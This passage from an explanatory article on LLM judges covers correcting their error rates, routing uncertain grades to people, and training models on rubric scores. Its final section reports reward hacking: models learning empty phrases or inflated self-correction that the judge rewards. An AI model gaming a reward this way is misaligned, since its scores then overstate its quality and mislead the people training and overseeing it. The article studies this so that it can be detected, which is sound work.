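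| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. The judge passed Gemma's right answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference correctly ranked Gemma first but overestimated its lead, and its interval excluded the true difference.

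The maths results show the risk of relying on a significance test to decide whether two models can safely share a correction. The judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers didn't differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied.

A judge that scores reasoning may have different error rates for systems that write in different styles. In BenGER, for instance, the judges agreed with the reviewers less on model-written solutions than on human-written ones. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each system, publishing them with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are high or differ widely between systems. This takes more expert time, but researchers need some expert grades from every system anyway to find out whether they can use the same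 error rates for all of them.

### Converting scores to the experts' scale

On a scale with several scores, the expert-graded sample can also show the average expert grade that corresponds to each of the judge's scores. Suppose the judge grades causal reasoning from 0 to 4, and experts give an average of 3.3 to the answers it scores 4, 2.1 to those it scores 3, and 1.2 to those it scores 2. Replacing each score with the matching expert average removes the judge's leniency, which matters when answers have to reach a pass mark. The answers stay in the same order, so the conversion doesn't improve the judge's ranking of them.

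Converting the scores also can't recover distinctions the judge doesn't make. If a judge gives a 3 to every answer that deserves a 2 or a 3, no conversion can separate the two groups. Lee and colleagues extend their correction of averages to scales like this one, but the equations have no unique solution for this judge.

A conversion can also stop working when the mix of answers changes. When 60% of answers are good, a pass from the judge in the first example is right 82% of the time. When only 20% are good, it is right 43% of the time, because there are more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake.

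Correcting the average also doesn't correct the individual verdicts. If 60 out of 100 answers should pass, this judge passes 12 bad ones and fails 6 good ones. The correction gets the total right but doesn't identify the 18 wrong verdicts.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

One way to look for wrong verdicts is to grade each answer several times and send it to a person when the grades disagree. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested this on students' short answers to science questions. Qwen 2.5 72B received a reference answer and a rubric and graded each answer ten times. An answer went to a person if the share of runs that agreed fell below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 55% to 95%. With ten runs, the 95% threshold requires all ten to agree.

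| Labels | Required agreement | Share graded by the judge | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, disagreement was a useful signal. The stricter rule referred another 12.6% of answers to people, and the figures imply that the judge was right on only about 52% of those, barely better than chance. With five categories, such as "partially correct" and "contradictory", the rule was much less efficient. It referred another 39% of answers, and the judge was right on about 53% of those, compared with 64% of those it left to the judge.

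Many of the judge's errors were consistent across runs. When all ten runs agreed, 19% of the verdicts were wrong if the judge had two labels to choose from, and 36% if it had five. If people perfectly graded every answer on which the runs disagreed, about 16% of all answers would still have the wrong label in the two-label case and 19% in the five-label case.

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar method in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. They used 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises from five assignments. GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B each graded every answer 20 times. The researchers chose the cut-off for "uncertain" on one assignment and tested it on the other four.

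Scores given with low certainty were more likely to be wrong. In a simulation that reused scores humans had already given, having people regrade only those answers improved accuracy and cut manual grading time by an estimated 40–90%. Pooling the three models made low certainty a more reliable sign of error, and 70–90% of students' grades then fell within the range given by four human graders. That range is easy to fall within where the four disagreed widely.

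These judges also consistently scored students much too low when run only once. Taking the majority of 20 runs reduced this bias but did not remove it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a group of models that included the larger GPT-5, the results suggested that such models might not need human review. This would need separate testing for causal arguments, since coding exercises usually have clearer standards.

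Asking the judge for a confidence level takes less compute than having it grade an answer 20 times. But judges report high confidence in most of their grades, so a cut-off that sounds strict, such as 80%, may flag almost none of them. The cut-off has to be based on the confidence levels the judge reports.

None of these signals detects errors that a judge makes consistently. If a judge overlooks the missing mechanism in the terse speed-limit answer in every run, it always gives the answer a 4 instead of a 3, and nobody checks the score. Judges often miss omissions, so unflagged errors may be especially common on reasoning dimensions.

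People therefore need to check a random sample of the confident grades as well. If they find 10 errors in 100 unflagged answers, the error rate among all unflagged answers is probably between 6% and 17%. The same sample can help correct the overall average if they weight it properly. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers, and experts pass 40% of them. The experts also check 100 of the 700 unflagged answers and pass 70%. Pooling these 400 grades gives a pass rate of 47.5%, but flagged answers are heavily overrepresented in the pool. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives 61%.

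### Training a model on the scores

In a common form of rubric-based training, the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. If the judge is equally lenient with every answer, this does no harm, because the average rises by the same amount as each score. But the judge has to rank answers to the same question correctly. High agreement over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee this, because it can come partly from easy distinctions between answers to different questions.

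Researchers who train on rubric scores often check the judge against people. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B to judge solutions to maths problems. Two of the researchers supplied verdicts on 664 rubric items from 100 solutions written during training, and the judge's kappa with those verdicts was 0.76. When the judge graded a solution again, it gave the same verdict 98.3% of the time.

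In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. They measured five judges' agreement with experts on 940 medical criteria, then used each judge to train Qwen2.5 7B. Before training, the model scored 23.4 out of 100 on held-out HealthBench questions.

| Judge used for training | Kappa with experts | Model's score after training |
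|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.80 | 56.6 |

Training with even the weakest judge nearly doubled the model's score, and the gains levelled off once kappa reached about 0.76. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing a judge, since two judges with a kappa of 0.74 produced models almost 8 points apart. This may be because kappa doesn't capture the pattern of a judge's errors. Scattered errors mostly average out over many training examples, but an error that always favours the same feature teaches the model to produce that feature.

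The final scores may also overstate how much the training improved the model. GPT-4.1 assigned them using the same kind of criteria and the same grading prompt as in training, so a model that had learned to exploit a weakness shared by GPT-4.1 and the training judge would have scored higher without being better. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam with an answer key, the model trained with Qwen3 32B improved only from 61.8 to 63.5. Zhou and colleagues point out that they trained it on open-ended questions, so the small gain on MedQA doesn't show that the larger gain in GPT-4.1's scores was false.

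When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with the sign of every criterion reversed, so that good behaviour lost points and bad behaviour gained them, its HealthBench score fell to 8.2. A judge's mistakes can also make the trained model worse, though to a lesser degree, because each one rewards something that the experts wouldn't.

This is also why agreement measured before training may not last. Suppose a judge grades the comparison point in the speed-limit rubric correctly, except that it also gives the point to any answer that says "compared with similar cities" without making a comparison. The table shows what could happen if training made this empty phrase common.

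| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that make a real comparison | 30% | 30% |
| Answers with only the empty phrase | 2% | 60% |
| Answers that earn the point from the judge | 32% | 90% |
| Judge's kappa with experts | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The scores have almost tripled and kappa has fallen sharply, although the judge is the same and the answers are no better. A check on ordinary answers would probably have missed the problem, because it affected only 1 answer in 50. Training finds such rare mistakes because it tries many answers and reinforces the ones that score well.

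Xie and colleagues describe a possible real case. They trained Qwen3 8B with a method that gives each solution one overall reward based on its rubric scores. The average number of phrases in which the model corrected itself rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per solution. They think the rubric score rewarded visible effort, such as rechecking, whether or not it improved the answer. Solutions that looped were right 24% of the time, compared with 53% for the others.

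The evidence for that explanation is incomplete because the comparison didn't include a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct, and such training might also have increased self-correction. If looping is defined more broadly to include repeated headings and paragraphs, it fell from 57% of solutions before training to 48% after. The training did improve average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, from 53% to 69%.

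Xie and colleagues instead assign each rubric item to a particular step and use its score to reward only that step, with a separate reward for a correct final answer. This reduced self-correction to 14.8 phrases per solution and raised average accuracy to 72.5%. They argue that a model therefore can't inflate its overall reward by gaming the rubric. That seems too strong, because the rubric scores still add to the reward. The reward for correct answers limits the damage, but questions about policy or real-world causes often have no answer that a program could check.

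For those questions, the best protection is to have experts grade new answers at several points during training, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's average score keeps rising while the experts' stays flat, the model is probably learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the researchers should fix the judge or stop training.
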